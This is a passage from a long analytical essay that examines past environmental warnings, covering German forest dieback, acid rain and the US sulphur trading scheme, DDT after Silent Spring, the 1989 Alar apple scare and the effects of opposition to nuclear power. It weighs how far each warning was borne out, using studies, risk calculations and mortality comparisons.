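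The West German authorities responded with annual surveys, in which foresters visited plots on a four-kilometre grid and graded trees by how much foliage was missing, from class 0 (healthy) to class 4 (dead). Between 1984 and 1992, trees did not move steadily towards class 4, as they would have if the forecasts had been correct. Tree deaths did not increase, and no large extra harvest was necessary. Conifers looked slightly better by the early 1990s, but the two main broadleaved species looked worse.

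The forests were also growing faster. In Baden-Württemberg, the state that contains the Black Forest, a forestry official reported in 1992 that growth, harvests and standing timber in public forests had all risen by almost 20 per cent in 20 years. Down To Earth's *The second coming* (1996) quoted the director of Freiburg's forest growth institute as saying there was more wood per acre than at any time in a century of measurement.

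### Why the forecasts failed

Nobody had systematically recorded thin crowns before 1983, so researchers could not tell whether the thinning was new. Kandler found earlier episodes that looked much the same. In the 1920s a Bavarian forestry official had classed between 21 and 51 per cent of the forest in different regions as endangered or diseased, and blamed hot, dry summers. The mid-1970s and early 1980s had also been dry. Another researcher examined about 2,000 spruces on old and recent postcards and found that thin crowns were at least as common before 1925 as in 1975–85.

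The forecasters were also wrong to assume that a tree with a thin crown would die, because many such trees recovered. Kandler followed a Munich spruce that had root disease and had lost most of its needles by 1982. It grew new roots, and five years later its crown was only slightly thin.

Some forests really were dying, which made the forecasts more believable. In the Ore Mountains, on the border between East Germany and Czechoslovakia, sulphur dioxide from the nearby lignite industry had killed conifers along the high ridge. The Bavarian campaign group BUND Naturschutz recalls in *Waldsterben 1.0 in den 1980er Jahren* that it took visitors and journalists there, sometimes two or three times a month. Kandler complained that the media often presented photographs of the ridge as typical *Waldsterben*, although the trees had died from a well-known kind of smoke damage.

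Kandler went further and argued that air pollution was unlikely to be a significant contributor to the thin crowns in West Germany. He cited a study of 7,016 survey sites that found no correlation between pollution and damage. In an experiment, researchers treated one plot of spruces with acid rain for six years, and two years later its crowns were slightly better than those in an untreated plot. These results are good evidence against a general collapse, but they do not show that acid rain is harmless to trees. Driscoll and Fakhraei still count the Central European decline among the effects of air pollution.

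The American evidence of harm is stronger. From the 1960s, more than half the large red spruces in the Adirondacks and Vermont's Green Mountains died. Acid mist had removed calcium from the cell membranes in their needles, which made the needles less able to survive freezing. In 1999 researchers at Hubbard Brook used a helicopter to spread a calcium mineral over a small valley, to replace the calcium that acid rain had removed. This reversed the decline in the health of red spruce and sugar maple. Acid rain could therefore kill or weaken trees of sensitive species in vulnerable places. The German forecasters had expected it to kill trees of every species across a whole region within a few years.

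### Did emission cuts save the German forests?

The short-term forecast of mass forest death was a false alarm, and West Germany's sulphur controls probably did not save the trees. Power stations began removing sulphur from their gases in 1983, which was probably too late to help forests that Ulrich expected to die by 1986. His theory attributed much of the danger to acid that had already built up in the soil, and damaged soils take decades or longer to recover.

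Earlier emission cuts did protect trees. In the industrial Rhine-Ruhr area, sulphur dioxide fell from more than 200 micrograms per cubic metre in the 1960s to about 30 by the late 1980s, and much of that drop came before the alarm. Kandler reports that conifers and lichens returned to places where they had been absent for almost a century. If sulphur pollution had stayed at its old level, more forests might have been damaged like those in the Ore Mountains. Nobody knows how far the damage would have spread over several more decades, and Wolfram Elling and his colleagues left the question open in their 2007 book on forest damage.

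### The American trading scheme

The US Congress acted in 1990 by amending the Clean Air Act. Earlier rules had usually set emission limits for each kind of plant or prescribed the equipment it must install. The new scheme limited total sulphur dioxide emissions and let power companies decide how to meet the limit. It worked as follows:

1. Congress aimed to cut annual emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. The scheme covered the 263 most polluting coal-fired generating units from 1995 and about 3,200 units from 2000, when a national cap of 8.95 million tons took effect.
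2. The government gave the plants free permits, called allowances, each good for one ton of sulphur dioxide.
3. Plants measured their emissions continuously and had to hold an allowance for every ton. They paid a fine of $2,000 for each ton they could not cover.
4. A plant that emitted less than its allowances permitted could sell the spare ones or save them for later. A plant that emitted more could buy allowances or cut its pollution.

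Suppose two plants must each cut one ton of pollution, and cutting a ton costs $100 at the first plant and $500 at the second. If each makes its own cut, the total cost is $600. If the first plant cuts two tons and sells an allowance to the second for $300, pollution falls by the same amount for $200, and both companies are better off.

Emissions from power plants fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, even though coal-fired generation rose by a quarter. By 2010 they were down to 5.1 million tons.

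The cost was far lower than the industry had predicted. According to the Environmental Defense Fund (2010), a campaign group that favours the scheme, power companies had forecast a cost of $1,000 to $1,500 a ton and electricity price rises of up to 10 per cent in many states. For most of the programme the cost was $100 to $200 a ton. In less partisan accounts, Swift (1996) described compliance costs in the first full year as remarkably low, and Schmalensee and Stavins conclude that costs were substantially below earlier forecasts. The price of an allowance exceeded $1,200 in 2005, but by then the government was planning a much tighter limit, and hurricanes and damaged railway tracks had disrupted fuel supplies.

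Cheaper rail freight, as well as trading, kept the cost low. The government had deregulated railway freight by 1980, and the average rate for carrying low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to Midwestern power plants fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Many plants could therefore cut emissions simply by switching to this coal. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early reductions to cheaper rail transport and two-thirds to the trading scheme. Freight rates had begun falling long before 1990, so the power companies could have allowed for this in their forecasts.

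### Most of the benefit came from cleaner air

Congress passed the law mainly to protect lakes and forests, but economists later found that most of its measurable benefit was to human health. Sulphur dioxide also forms sulphate particles less than 2.5 micrometres across, which people inhale. *A fresh look at the benefits and costs* (Chestnut and Mills, 2005) compared new estimates with those from 1990 and found that health benefits were much more prominent in the new ones. Schmalensee and Stavins combined Chestnut and Mills's results with other studies.

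| Annual benefit or cost | Billions of dollars (2000 prices) |
|---|---|
| Fewer deaths | 50–100 |
| Less illness | 3–7 |
| Better visibility in recreation areas | 2–3 |
| Better visibility in residential areas | 2–3 |
| Ecosystems | 0.5 |
| Total benefits | 59–116 |
| Costs | 0.5–2 |

Schmalensee and Stavins attribute more than 95 per cent of the benefits to health, although the figures here suggest a share closer to 90 per cent. The dollar amounts depend heavily on the value economists place on preventing a death, but even a much lower value would leave the benefits well above the costs.

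Without the health benefits, the law would look much less impressive. The estimated benefit to ecosystems only matches the lowest estimate of costs, although at least one study put it above the costs. In 1990, some economists expected total benefits to roughly equal costs. Researchers already suspected harm to health, as Kulp's list shows, but the strongest evidence about fine particles came in the decade after the law passed. Schmalensee and Stavins conclude that the government did "the right thing for the wrong reason". The programme's success therefore does not prove that the original warnings about lakes and forests were right.

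### How far the lakes and soils have recovered

Rain has lost most of its excess acidity. At Hubbard Brook, its average pH had risen to 5.1 by 2016–17, close to the natural level. Lakes and streams have improved more slowly. In 43 Adirondack lakes, the average capacity to neutralise acid rose from 3 to 30 microequivalents per litre between 1984 and 2012, according to *Response of fish assemblages to declining acidic deposition in Adirondack Mountain lakes*. But fish had not recovered widely, according to the US Geological Survey's 2016 summary of that research, and they may need more time to return to lakes where they had disappeared.

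The news from streams is better. MidCurrent's *Adirondack Brook Trout Are Recolonizing Streams Lost to Acid Rain* (2026) describes a December 2025 Geological Survey study that found brook trout in 33 of 42 Adirondack streams, up from 20 in the early 1980s. The average number of fish species per stream also more than doubled.

Recovery is uneven elsewhere. In Massachusetts, pH rose in 31 per cent of monitored water bodies between 1983 and 2025, fell in 9 per cent and stayed the same in 60 per cent, according to UMass Amherst's *2025 ARM Results* (2025). As acid rain declines, soils also release more natural organic matter, which turns lake water brown. In the Adirondacks, this browning and a warming climate are together making many lakes less suitable for trout, according to research described by NE CASC, a climate science centre.

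Soils are recovering most slowly. Studies with data up to 2004 found that they were still acidifying despite the cuts, according to Scientific American. A 2015 study found that some northeastern soils had begun to improve, but the latest results from Hubbard Brook are less encouraging. Bernhardt, Rosi and colleagues (2025) used six decades of measurements from three neighbouring valleys. Loggers cleared one in 1983–84, researchers treated another with calcium in 1999, and the third served as a comparison.

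Since 1987 the stream in the logged valley had been far less acidic than those in the other two valleys, although all three valleys received the same acid rain. Cary Institute's *Forests recovering from acid rain mine rocks for nutrients* explains that the regrowing trees were short of nutrients and extracted them from rock with their roots. This also released calcium, which washed into the stream and made it less acidic while the soil kept losing nutrients. Soil can therefore be deteriorating even when the stream looks healthier. Beech has largely replaced sugar maple in the logged valley, and the researchers warn that such forests remain highly vulnerable to further logging or any return of acid pollution.

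## Pesticide and chemical alarms from Silent Spring to Alar

Farmers and governments use pesticides to protect crops and kill insects that carry disease, so a false alarm about a pesticide can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. Critics have accused the American biologist Rachel Carson of raising such an alarm, with deadly results, in her 1962 book *Silent Spring*, which attacked the careless use of DDT and other synthetic insecticides. Critics have also used the word "hoax" for the 1989 campaign against Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples.

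### What Carson claimed

The Swiss chemist Paul Müller discovered in 1939 that DDT kills insects. DDT stopped a typhus epidemic in Naples during World War II, and American farmers then adopted it widely. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* opens in an imagined town where the birds have vanished. She acknowledged that no single town had suffered everything she described, so the scene was an illustration, not a forecast. She claimed that pesticides were killing birds and other wildlife, that insects were becoming resistant, and that repeated small exposures could cause cancer and other harm in people. She wanted farmers to use less toxic chemicals but did not call for an end to all spraying.

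Carson was right about resistance: insects were already becoming resistant to pesticides when she wrote. Spraying kills the susceptible insects and leaves the resistant ones to breed. *DDT*, a history by Bouwman, Bornman and colleagues for the European Environment Agency, reports that a speaker at Müller's Nobel Prize ceremony in 1948 mentioned flies that DDT no longer killed. In the fifty years after Carson's book, more than 450 species of insects and related animals became resistant to at least one pesticide.

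### Birds and their eggshells

Some of Carson's evidence on birds came from the American Midwest, where officials sprayed elms with DDT to kill the beetles that spread Dutch elm disease (Macmillan, *I Want My DDT*). Earthworms ate the fallen leaves, and robins that ate the earthworms died. Carson also reported that bald eagles were raising very few young, but nobody yet knew why.

The explanation came from studying old eggs. DDT breaks down into DDE, which lasts even longer and builds up in fat. Concentrations rise at each step of the food chain, so birds that eat fish or other birds receive the most. In a laying female, DDE reduces the supply of calcium to the eggshell, leaving it thin enough that the parent may crush it while sitting on the nest.

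In 1967 the British ecologist Derek Ratcliffe examined eggs that collectors had taken over many decades. He compared the thickness of the shells without breaking them by dividing each shell's weight by its length times its breadth. Peregrine falcon shells had changed little until the late 1940s, when DDT came into general use, and then abruptly became almost a fifth lighter for their size. A year later Joseph Hickey and Daniel Anderson reported the same pattern in the United States. They measured 1,729 eggs and found that shells had thinned by 19 per cent or more since 1947 in three birds of prey whose populations were collapsing. In herring gull eggs from five states, shells were thinner where pesticide residues were higher. Feeding experiments then ruled out coincidence, since captive kestrels that ate DDE, a breakdown product of DDT, laid eggs with shells about 10 per cent thinner.

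Birds of prey recovered after the United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972. Known pairs of bald eagles outside Alaska and Hawaii rose from fewer than 500 in 1963 to nearly 10,000 by 2007. Legal protection from shooting helped the eagles, and captive breeding helped the peregrines, but protection from shooting cannot explain why eggshells became thicker again as DDE levels fell. In Britain, DDT was not the only cause of the falcons' decline, because another insecticide, dieldrin, had killed many adults outright. Carson's warning proved correct for birds of prey, and the bans averted further losses.

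### DDT and human health

Carson had much less evidence about people, but she wrote that some defects in future children would "most certainly be caused by these chemicals". Ten years later, even opponents of DDT conceded that there might be little evidence of direct harm to humans, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975). They based their case mainly on the damage to wildlife.

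Stronger evidence appeared in 2007. Barbara Cohn and her colleagues measured DDT in blood that Californian women had given between 1959 and 1967, and compared 129 women who developed breast cancer before age 50 with 129 who did not. Among those aged 14 or younger in 1945, when DDT reached the public, women in the highest third of DDT levels were five times as likely to develop the disease as those in the lowest third. The researchers found no link among women who were older in 1945. If the danger comes from exposure before or during puberty, most earlier studies would have missed it because they looked at exposure in adults.

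The result came from a small group of women, and those with high DDT levels may have differed in other ways. In 2015 the same team found more breast cancer among daughters whose mothers had high levels during pregnancy. That year the International Agency for Research on Cancer moved DDT from "possibly" to "probably" carcinogenic. This evidence makes Carson's suspicion about cancer reasonable, but she was too certain about birth defects. In South Africa, mothers in villages sprayed with DDT had a 33 per cent greater chance of having a son with a urogenital defect, and Bouwman and colleagues say more studies are needed to establish whether DDT was the cause.

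### Did the ban cause millions of malaria deaths?

In Michael Crichton's 2004 novel *State of Fear*, a character claims that banning DDT killed more people than Hitler. Commentators have made similar claims in earnest, usually blaming Carson.

The American ban on DDT still allowed spraying against malaria. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, ended nearly all remaining uses in the United States but exempted public health, quarantine, a few minor crops and exports, according to EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972). American use had already fallen from nearly 80 million pounds in 1959 to about 13 million in 1971, most of it on cotton. The decline was partly due to resistant insects and better alternatives.

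The worldwide campaign to eradicate malaria had also failed before the ban. The World Health Organization gave up the goal in 1969, partly because mosquitoes had become resistant. Money was another problem, since the campaign depended on donors and on governments that lost interest when cases fell. Sri Lanka reduced its cases from more than a million a year in the 1940s to 17 in 1963 and then stopped routine spraying. Within a few years it had a large epidemic, which was not caused by any environmental ban.

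Restricting DDT on farms may even have helped malaria control, because crop spraying also exposes mosquitoes to the chemical and favours the resistant ones. Disease control needs far less DDT than farming does. Health workers spray it on the inside walls of houses, using at most about 128 grams per house each year, according to Bouwman and colleagues. At that rate, the DDT that Americans used in 1959 would have treated about 280 million houses for a year.

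Critics have a better case against the later pressure on poorer countries to stop using DDT. Some aid agencies were reluctant to pay for it, and in the late 1990s some environmental groups sought a deadline for ending its use worldwide. In 1996 South Africa replaced DDT with pyrethroids, another class of insecticide. *Anopheles funestus*, a mosquito that spreads malaria very effectively, was resistant to pyrethroids but not to DDT, and it reinvaded the country. Reported malaria cases rose from fewer than 10,000 in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2000. The government brought DDT back and cases fell, although a better drug introduced at about the same time also helped.

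This mistake did serious harm, but Bouwman and colleagues describe the combination of circumstances as unique to South Africa. The 2004 Stockholm Convention, which restricts long-lasting pollutants, let countries continue using DDT against disease. To support a death toll in the millions, critics would have to count only deaths in places where DDT still worked and where spraying had stopped because of outside pressure, not cost or mosquito resistance. Instead, they often count malaria deaths since 1972, as if DDT would have prevented them.

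### Alar on apples

Alar was the trade name of daminozide, which the Uniroyal Chemical Company sold to apple growers from 1968. It kept apples on the tree longer and made them firmer and redder. American law classed it as a pesticide, although it killed no pests. The concern was UDMH, a compound that contaminated Alar and also formed when Alar broke down. Apple sauce and juice were a particular concern because heating speeds up the breakdown and small children consume a lot of both.

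Studies in the 1970s linked both chemicals to tumours in laboratory animals. The EPA drafted a ban in 1985, but its scientific advisers considered those studies too flawed to use in calculating the risk. According to its 1989 Federal Register notice, the agency then ordered Uniroyal to run better tests and limited how much Alar growers could use. Early results arrived in January 1989, and on 1 February the EPA announced that it would move to ban Alar on food. It left the chemical on sale in the meantime because it did not consider the danger immediate.

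On 26 February 1989 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* told about 40 million viewers that a chemical sprayed on apples was "the most potent cancer-causing agent in our food supply". The programme relied on *Intolerable Risk*, a report by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. The NRDC estimated that between 5,500 and 6,200 children would eventually develop cancer from eight pesticides they ate before the age of six, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Preschoolers Face ‘Intolerable Risk’ From Pesticides, Group Says* (1989).

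Schools took apples off their menus and sales collapsed. The Spokesman-Review reported that economists at Washington State University put the loss to that state's apple industry at $133 million. Uniroyal stopped selling Alar for food crops in June, and the EPA cancelled those uses in November.

### From mice to children

Nobody had studied people who swallowed UDMH, so both the EPA and the NRDC had to estimate human risk from animals. The usual method has four steps:

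1. Researchers give animals large doses for most of their lives and count the tumours. Small doses would require an impractical number of animals.
2. Statisticians draw a line from the high doses down to zero. Its slope, after an adjustment for the difference in size between animals and people, is the chemical's potency, *q*.
3. Analysts estimate a person's average daily dose, *d*, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, from surveys of diet and measurements of residues.
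4. They multiply the two. The extra lifetime risk of cancer is q × d.

EPA's *Provisional Peer-Reviewed Toxicity Values for 1,1-Dimethylhydrazine* (2009) summarises one of Uniroyal's studies, in which benign lung tumours developed in 5 of 49 untreated female mice and in 20 of 49 that drank 2.7 milligrams of UDMH per kilogram each day. The dose therefore caused tumours in about 34 per cent of the mice that would otherwise have escaped them. Dividing 0.34 by 2.7 gives a slope of 0.13. In the 1980s regulators usually scaled doses by body surface, not weight, which multiplies a mouse's slope by about 13 and gives a human potency of roughly 1.7. Official figures were higher, partly because regulators use a cautious upper limit for the slope. California calculated 2.8 in 1992, and the EPA calculated 8.66 in 1984 from an older mouse study.

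A hypothetical example shows how much the estimated risk from the same juice depends on the remaining assumptions. Suppose a 15-kilogram child drinks 150 grams of juice a day containing 0.01 milligrams of UDMH per kilogram. The daily dose is 0.0001 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. At California's potency, a lifetime at that dose would cause 280 extra cancers per million people. If the exposure lasts six years and the analyst averages it over a 70-year life, the figure drops to 24. Using the older potency raises it to 74. If the analyst also assumes that a dose in early childhood does three times as much harm as a later one, it reaches about 220.

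### Why the two estimates differed

| | EPA | NRDC |
|---|---|---|
| People and period | General population, exposed for a lifetime | Preschool children, exposed before the age of six |
| Extra cancers per million | 45 | About 250 on average, about 910 for the heaviest consumers |
| Source of the potency | Early results of Uniroyal's new mouse tests | An EPA value from the older mouse study |
| Diet survey | 1977 | 1985, with a smaller sample |
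| Early childhood | No extra weight | Extra weight |

The EPA complained that the NRDC's figures were up to 100 times its own. HuffPost's *The True Alar Story III*, by a former NRDC employee, replied that the NRDC's 250 cancers were only about five times the EPA's 45. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the NRDC counted only the harm from exposure in early childhood, while the EPA counted exposure over a whole lifetime. If the EPA's 45 cancers were spread evenly over 70 years of exposure, the first six years would account for about four, and the NRDC's figure would be some 65 times as high. The true gap was narrower, since small children eat more apple for their weight than adults do.

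Diet surveys explain little of the difference between the EPA and NRDC estimates. Fruit consumption by preschoolers was 30 per cent higher in the 1985 survey, too small an increase to account for even a fivefold difference. The assumed potency and the treatment of childhood exposure mattered much more. The EPA had good reason to object to the older mouse study, which its advisers had rejected, and the new tests implied a lower potency. The NRDC also had good reason to treat children separately, since they eat differently from adults and have more years ahead in which a tumour can develop. Zeise, Painter and colleagues (1991) examined these choices in *Alar in Fruit* and found that some reasonable assumptions gave risks above both estimates.

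Both risks were small for any one child. About one American in five died of cancer at the time, and an extra 250 cases per million would raise a 20 per cent risk to 20.025 per cent. No survey of cancer rates could detect such a change, so later health records cannot show who was right.

### Neither a hoax nor a vindication

The American Council on Science and Health, a group with industry funding, has long called the episode a baseless scare. It points out that 80 per cent of the male mice in one test died early from poisoning rather than cancer. That criticism of the test is fair, and EPA scientists later agreed that the doses were probably too high. But the lung tumours in the example above came from a second test at lower doses, and a third test found liver tumours in rats. The EPA had also already decided to seek a ban before the broadcast, based on an estimated risk 45 times the level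 it considered negligible.

Official reassurances were unreliable as well. The EPA first said growers had used Alar on about 4 per cent of the crop, then raised the figure to as much as 15 per cent. Consumers Union, which publishes *Consumer Reports*, found Alar in 11 of the 20 red apples it tested.

Neither the ban nor the courts confirmed the NRDC's estimate, although the journalist Negin argues in *The Alar "Scare" Was for Real* that they proved the warning right. The ban shows only that the EPA thought the chemical's risk outweighed its benefits. Apple growers sued CBS and lost on appeal in the Ninth Circuit's *Auvil v. CBS 60 Minutes* (1995) because they had failed to show that CBS's statements were false. The judges rejected their only scientific argument, that animal tests cannot indicate a risk to people. But the claim that Alar was the most potent carcinogen in food was wrong, since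 aflatoxin, a mould poison sometimes found in peanuts and maize, is far more potent.

Negin himself accepts that viewers confused a slow, cumulative risk with an immediate one. An apple already in a lunchbox posed no significant danger, and the NRDC had not told parents to stop buying fruit. The panic was excessive, but withdrawing Alar was a sensible precaution because growers could manage without it. The president of the International Apple Institute said in 1990 that losing it was "not a major catastrophe". Most of the growers' losses came from the sudden boycott, which an earlier, orderly phase-out might have prevented.

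The NRDC's broader complaint that the rules neglected children was better supported than its cancer figures. In 1993 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reported that officials did not base pesticide residue limits mainly on health and did not specifically consider children when setting them. In 1996 Congress required an extra margin of safety for children.

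## Opposition to nuclear power and the results of its success

From the 1970s onwards, campaigners in Europe and North America stopped planned reactors, kept finished ones from opening and helped persuade governments to close working ones. A country that gives up nuclear power still needs the electricity, and some economists have argued that closing reactors killed more people than nuclear accidents did, because the replacement power was dirtier or more expensive.

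### What opponents warned of and what they won

The campaigners made four main claims. They said that a reactor could melt down and contaminate a wide area. They said that spent fuel would stay dangerous for many thousands of years, and that nobody had a permanent place to put it. They also argued that nuclear power would help more countries build nuclear weapons, and that the plants would cost far more than their builders promised.

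Opponents were right that there was no permanent place to put the waste. About 70 years after the first full-scale nuclear power station opened, nearly all the world's spent fuel is in temporary storage. It has done little measurable harm there, but that doesn't guarantee it will be safe for thousands of years. Nuclear power is also linked to weapons, though less closely than many campaigners suggested. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, but most nuclear-armed states produced their material in military plants.

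In several early victories, opponents stopped a plant before it began commercial operation. In February 1975 thousands of people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, a village in the wine country of south-western Germany, and the power company never built it. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5 per cent to 49.5 against opening their finished plant at Zwentendorf. The Shoreham plant on Long Island, near New York City, cost more than $5 billion, but the county government refused to help plan an evacuation, and in 1989 the owner agreed to close the plant.

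Accidents brought opponents larger victories. In 1987, a year after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and their government then closed the country's remaining reactors. They voted against reviving it in 2011, three months after a tsunami led to three meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. In Ukraine, according to The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown*, an environmental group called Green World helped organise huge demonstrations in 1989, and in 1990 parliament declared a five-year halt to new plants. It lifted the halt in 1993 because the country was short of power. Germany shut eight reactors in 2011, soon after Fukushima, and the last three in April 2023.

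### Deaths from nuclear power and from coal

Coal plants harm people through the smoke they emit in normal operation, whereas the main fear about nuclear power is a rare accident. Researchers compare the two by calculating how many deaths each causes per terawatt-hour of electricity, roughly the amount 300,000 European households use in a year. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, by the climate scientists Kharecha and Hansen, uses European estimates that cover accidents and pollution at every stage from mining to waste disposal.

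| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 28.67 | 7.15–114 |
| Natural gas | 2.82 | 0.7–11.2 |
| Nuclear | 0.074 | not given |

By these averages, coal kills nearly 400 times as many people as nuclear power for the same amount of electricity. Even the lowest coal figure is almost 100 times the nuclear one.

The nuclear figure depends on how researchers count radiation deaths. It implies about 4,900 deaths worldwide between 1971 and 2009, on the assumption that even a tiny dose of radiation adds a proportionate risk of cancer. The United Nations committee on radiation could conclusively attribute only 43 deaths to radiation from Chernobyl by 2006: 28 plant staff or emergency workers and 15 people with thyroid cancer. But 43 is a minimum, because researchers using health records cannot detect a few thousand extra cancers among the millions that Europeans develop anyway.

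Higher estimates of Chernobyl's death toll do not change the ranking. The 4,900 deaths correspond to about 66,000 terawatt-hours of electricity. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the three worst-affected countries, projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the most exposed people, which would add 0.06 deaths per terawatt-hour. Ian Fairlie and David Sumner, writing for Green members of the European Parliament, projected 30,000 to 60,000 deaths worldwide. Their upper figure would add 0.9 deaths per terawatt-hour, about an eighth of the lowest estimate for coal.

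These figures predate the Fukushima accident. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a brief from the Cato Institute, an American free-market think tank, gives a projection of 130 deaths from radiation and an estimate of 1,232 from the evacuation. Many of those who died in the evacuation were elderly people whom the authorities had moved from hospitals and care homes. It is fair to count the evacuation deaths because the accident caused the evacuation, but they would raise the rate by only about 0.02.

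### What replaced the reactors in Germany

These averages cannot show what a particular closure did, because that depends on which other plants ran more in its place. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used hourly records from 2010 to 2019 to train a model that predicted each German power plant's output from demand, fuel prices, renewable supply and grid limits. They then ran the model with and without the closures that followed Fukushima, and estimated the closures' effect from the difference.

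Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost power. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022), a summary of the published study, reports that this held even after the researchers allowed for faster investment in renewables. They put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. An earlier version of the study had estimated about $12 billion and 1,100 deaths a year, and people still quote those larger figures.

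This is good evidence that the closures did harm. German coal generation fell over the decade, but it would have fallen further if the reactors had stayed open. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) gives much larger totals of 24,000 premature deaths and 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by March 2026. That is about 1,600 deaths a year, well above even the estimate in the earlier version of the academic study. WePlanet campaigns for nuclear power, and its report is not peer-reviewed.

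Campaigners did much to bring about the German closures. Their movement helped to found the Green party, and a government that included the Greens negotiated the first phase-out in 2000. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed that decision within months because of the Fukushima accident. The accident would probably not have had this effect without decades of organised opposition, since France, Britain and the United States kept their reactors running after it. In a 2015 survey, 81 per cent of Germans supported the phase-out. Deschenes suggests that people can easily picture a nuclear accident, while nobody can trace a particular death to a particular coal plant.

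### Higher electricity prices in Japan

Japan shut down all its reactors in the years after the Fukushima accident and replaced their output with more expensive imported fossil fuels. In a 2019 working paper, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi found that people responded to the higher price by using less energy, and that more of them died in very cold weather. They concluded that ending nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the accident.

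Cato's brief says that the price rises probably caused more deaths than the accident within four years, if the results hold for the whole country. The brief counts 1,362 deaths from the accident, including evacuation deaths and projected cancers, so the price rises would have to cause only about 340 extra deaths a year to exceed that total. More than a million people die in Japan every year, so an increase that small can be detected only with a statistical model. The abstract of the journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), repeats the finding about cold weather but omits the comparison with the accident.

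The comparison was a poor test of the shutdown because Japan stopped its reactors to prevent another accident. The deaths from high prices should be compared with the expected harm from a future accident. Three meltdowns and the discovery that regulators had been too lax led to the shutdown more than protest did, although local opposition and lawsuits later kept some reactors closed for longer.

### How far protest explains the industry's decline

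Supporters of nuclear power often cite a much larger number, Kharecha and Hansen's estimate that it prevented 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009. Kharecha and Hansen assumed that fossil fuels would otherwise have generated the electricity, with coal replacing each reactor that produced more than 65 per cent of its maximum output and gas replacing the rest. Coal would have supplied about 95 per cent of the replacement electricity. They then multiplied the electricity by the death rates in the table. After Benjamin Sovacool and his colleagues criticised the study, *Response to comment on "Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions"* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) denied that it had treated nuclear power as the only major alternative to fossil fuels or used the worst estimates for coal.

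The 1.84 million deaths are those that reactors prevented by running. To blame protesters for deaths, a critic would also need to know how many more reactors companies would have built without the protests.

In a preliminary draft of *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) tried to estimate how many reactors were not built because of the Chernobyl accident, rather than because of protest. They compared 34 countries before and after the accident and found that each added an average of 0.3 fewer reactors a year afterwards, or 389 fewer in total over 38 years. Satellite data suggested that the air in nearby cities became cleaner after a nuclear plant opened, and the economists estimated that this saved about 816,000 years of life per plant. Multiplying that figure by the 389 missing reactors gave 318 million lost years of life.

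The economists write that this figure "should not be interpreted literally", and it is probably much too high. The 389 are individual reactors, but the 816,000 years are for a whole plant, which often has several reactors. The method also attributes nearly every change after 1986 to Chernobyl. Its results imply that the United States would have built 173 more reactors, yet American power companies had ordered none since 1978 and eventually cancelled every one they had ordered after 1973.

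Weak demand was one reason for these cancellations. American electricity use had doubled about every ten years until the early 1970s, and companies ordered reactors assuming this would continue. But growth slowed sharply once electricity stopped getting cheaper, as Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* points out. High interest rates also made it very expensive to borrow for a plant that might take ten years to build.

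It is harder to determine how much protest added to the cost of nuclear power. Opponents used hearings and lawsuits to delay plants, and regulators often changed the requirements during construction. Companies then paid interest for longer on plants that earned nothing, so the warning about cost was partly self-fulfilling. Makarin and colleagues note that recent Chinese reactors took four to six years and cost about $2 billion each, while the estimate for two reactors in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion. Public opposition cannot explain all of that gap, since Chinese companies had cheaper labour and recent experience building reactors. Some of the American rules also corrected faults that the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had exposed.

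France had large protests too, but its state-owned power company kept building, and the country had 43 reactors by 1985. Protest seems to have stopped reactors mainly where local governments, courts or voters could block them, and where the finances were already weak. An earlier abstract of the Chernobyl research, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, similarly links the slowdown to construction delays in democracies.

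Nuclear power's commercial rivals also took advantage of public fear. After Chernobyl, British MPs sponsored by miners' unions gave many more speeches against nuclear power, but did not speak more about health in general. In the United States, donations from fossil fuel companies became associated with votes against nuclear power. These patterns make it harder to attribute nuclear power's decline to environmental campaigners alone, though they do not prove that the money or sponsorship changed the outcome.

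### Possible benefits of the opposition

Pressure from opponents may have made the remaining plants safer. American regulators demanded better control rooms and operator training after Three Mile Island, and no American power reactor has melted down since. Regulators would probably have demanded much of this without protests, because the accident had frightened them too. But the lack of new construction made plants less safe, because power companies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement. Makarin and colleagues estimate that after Chernobyl, the average age of reactors in democracies rose by almost four years relative to reactors elsewhere. Their model, based on past incidents, predicts more accidents at older plants.

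The German movement also helped make renewable energy cheap. The coalition that negotiated the first phase-out passed a law in 2000 that guaranteed high prices for renewable power. German demand then helped manufacturers expand and cut the price of solar panels worldwide. The estimates for the German closures do not include this benefit. But the law came 11 years before most of those closures, so Germany could have kept the subsidies without closing the reactors.

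### Accidents too rare to count

Opponents can also reply that the past death toll understates the danger, because a few decades are too short to show how bad a rare accident might be. Makarin and colleagues cite an estimated risk for older American reactors of one core-damaging accident in 20,000 years of operation. The world's power reactors have now run for a combined 20,000 years or so, with three major meltdown accidents instead of one. This does not prove the American estimate wrong, because Chernobyl was a Soviet design with serious flaws. Three accidents are also too few to establish the true rate, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from one accident in about 32,000 reactor-years to one in about 2,300.

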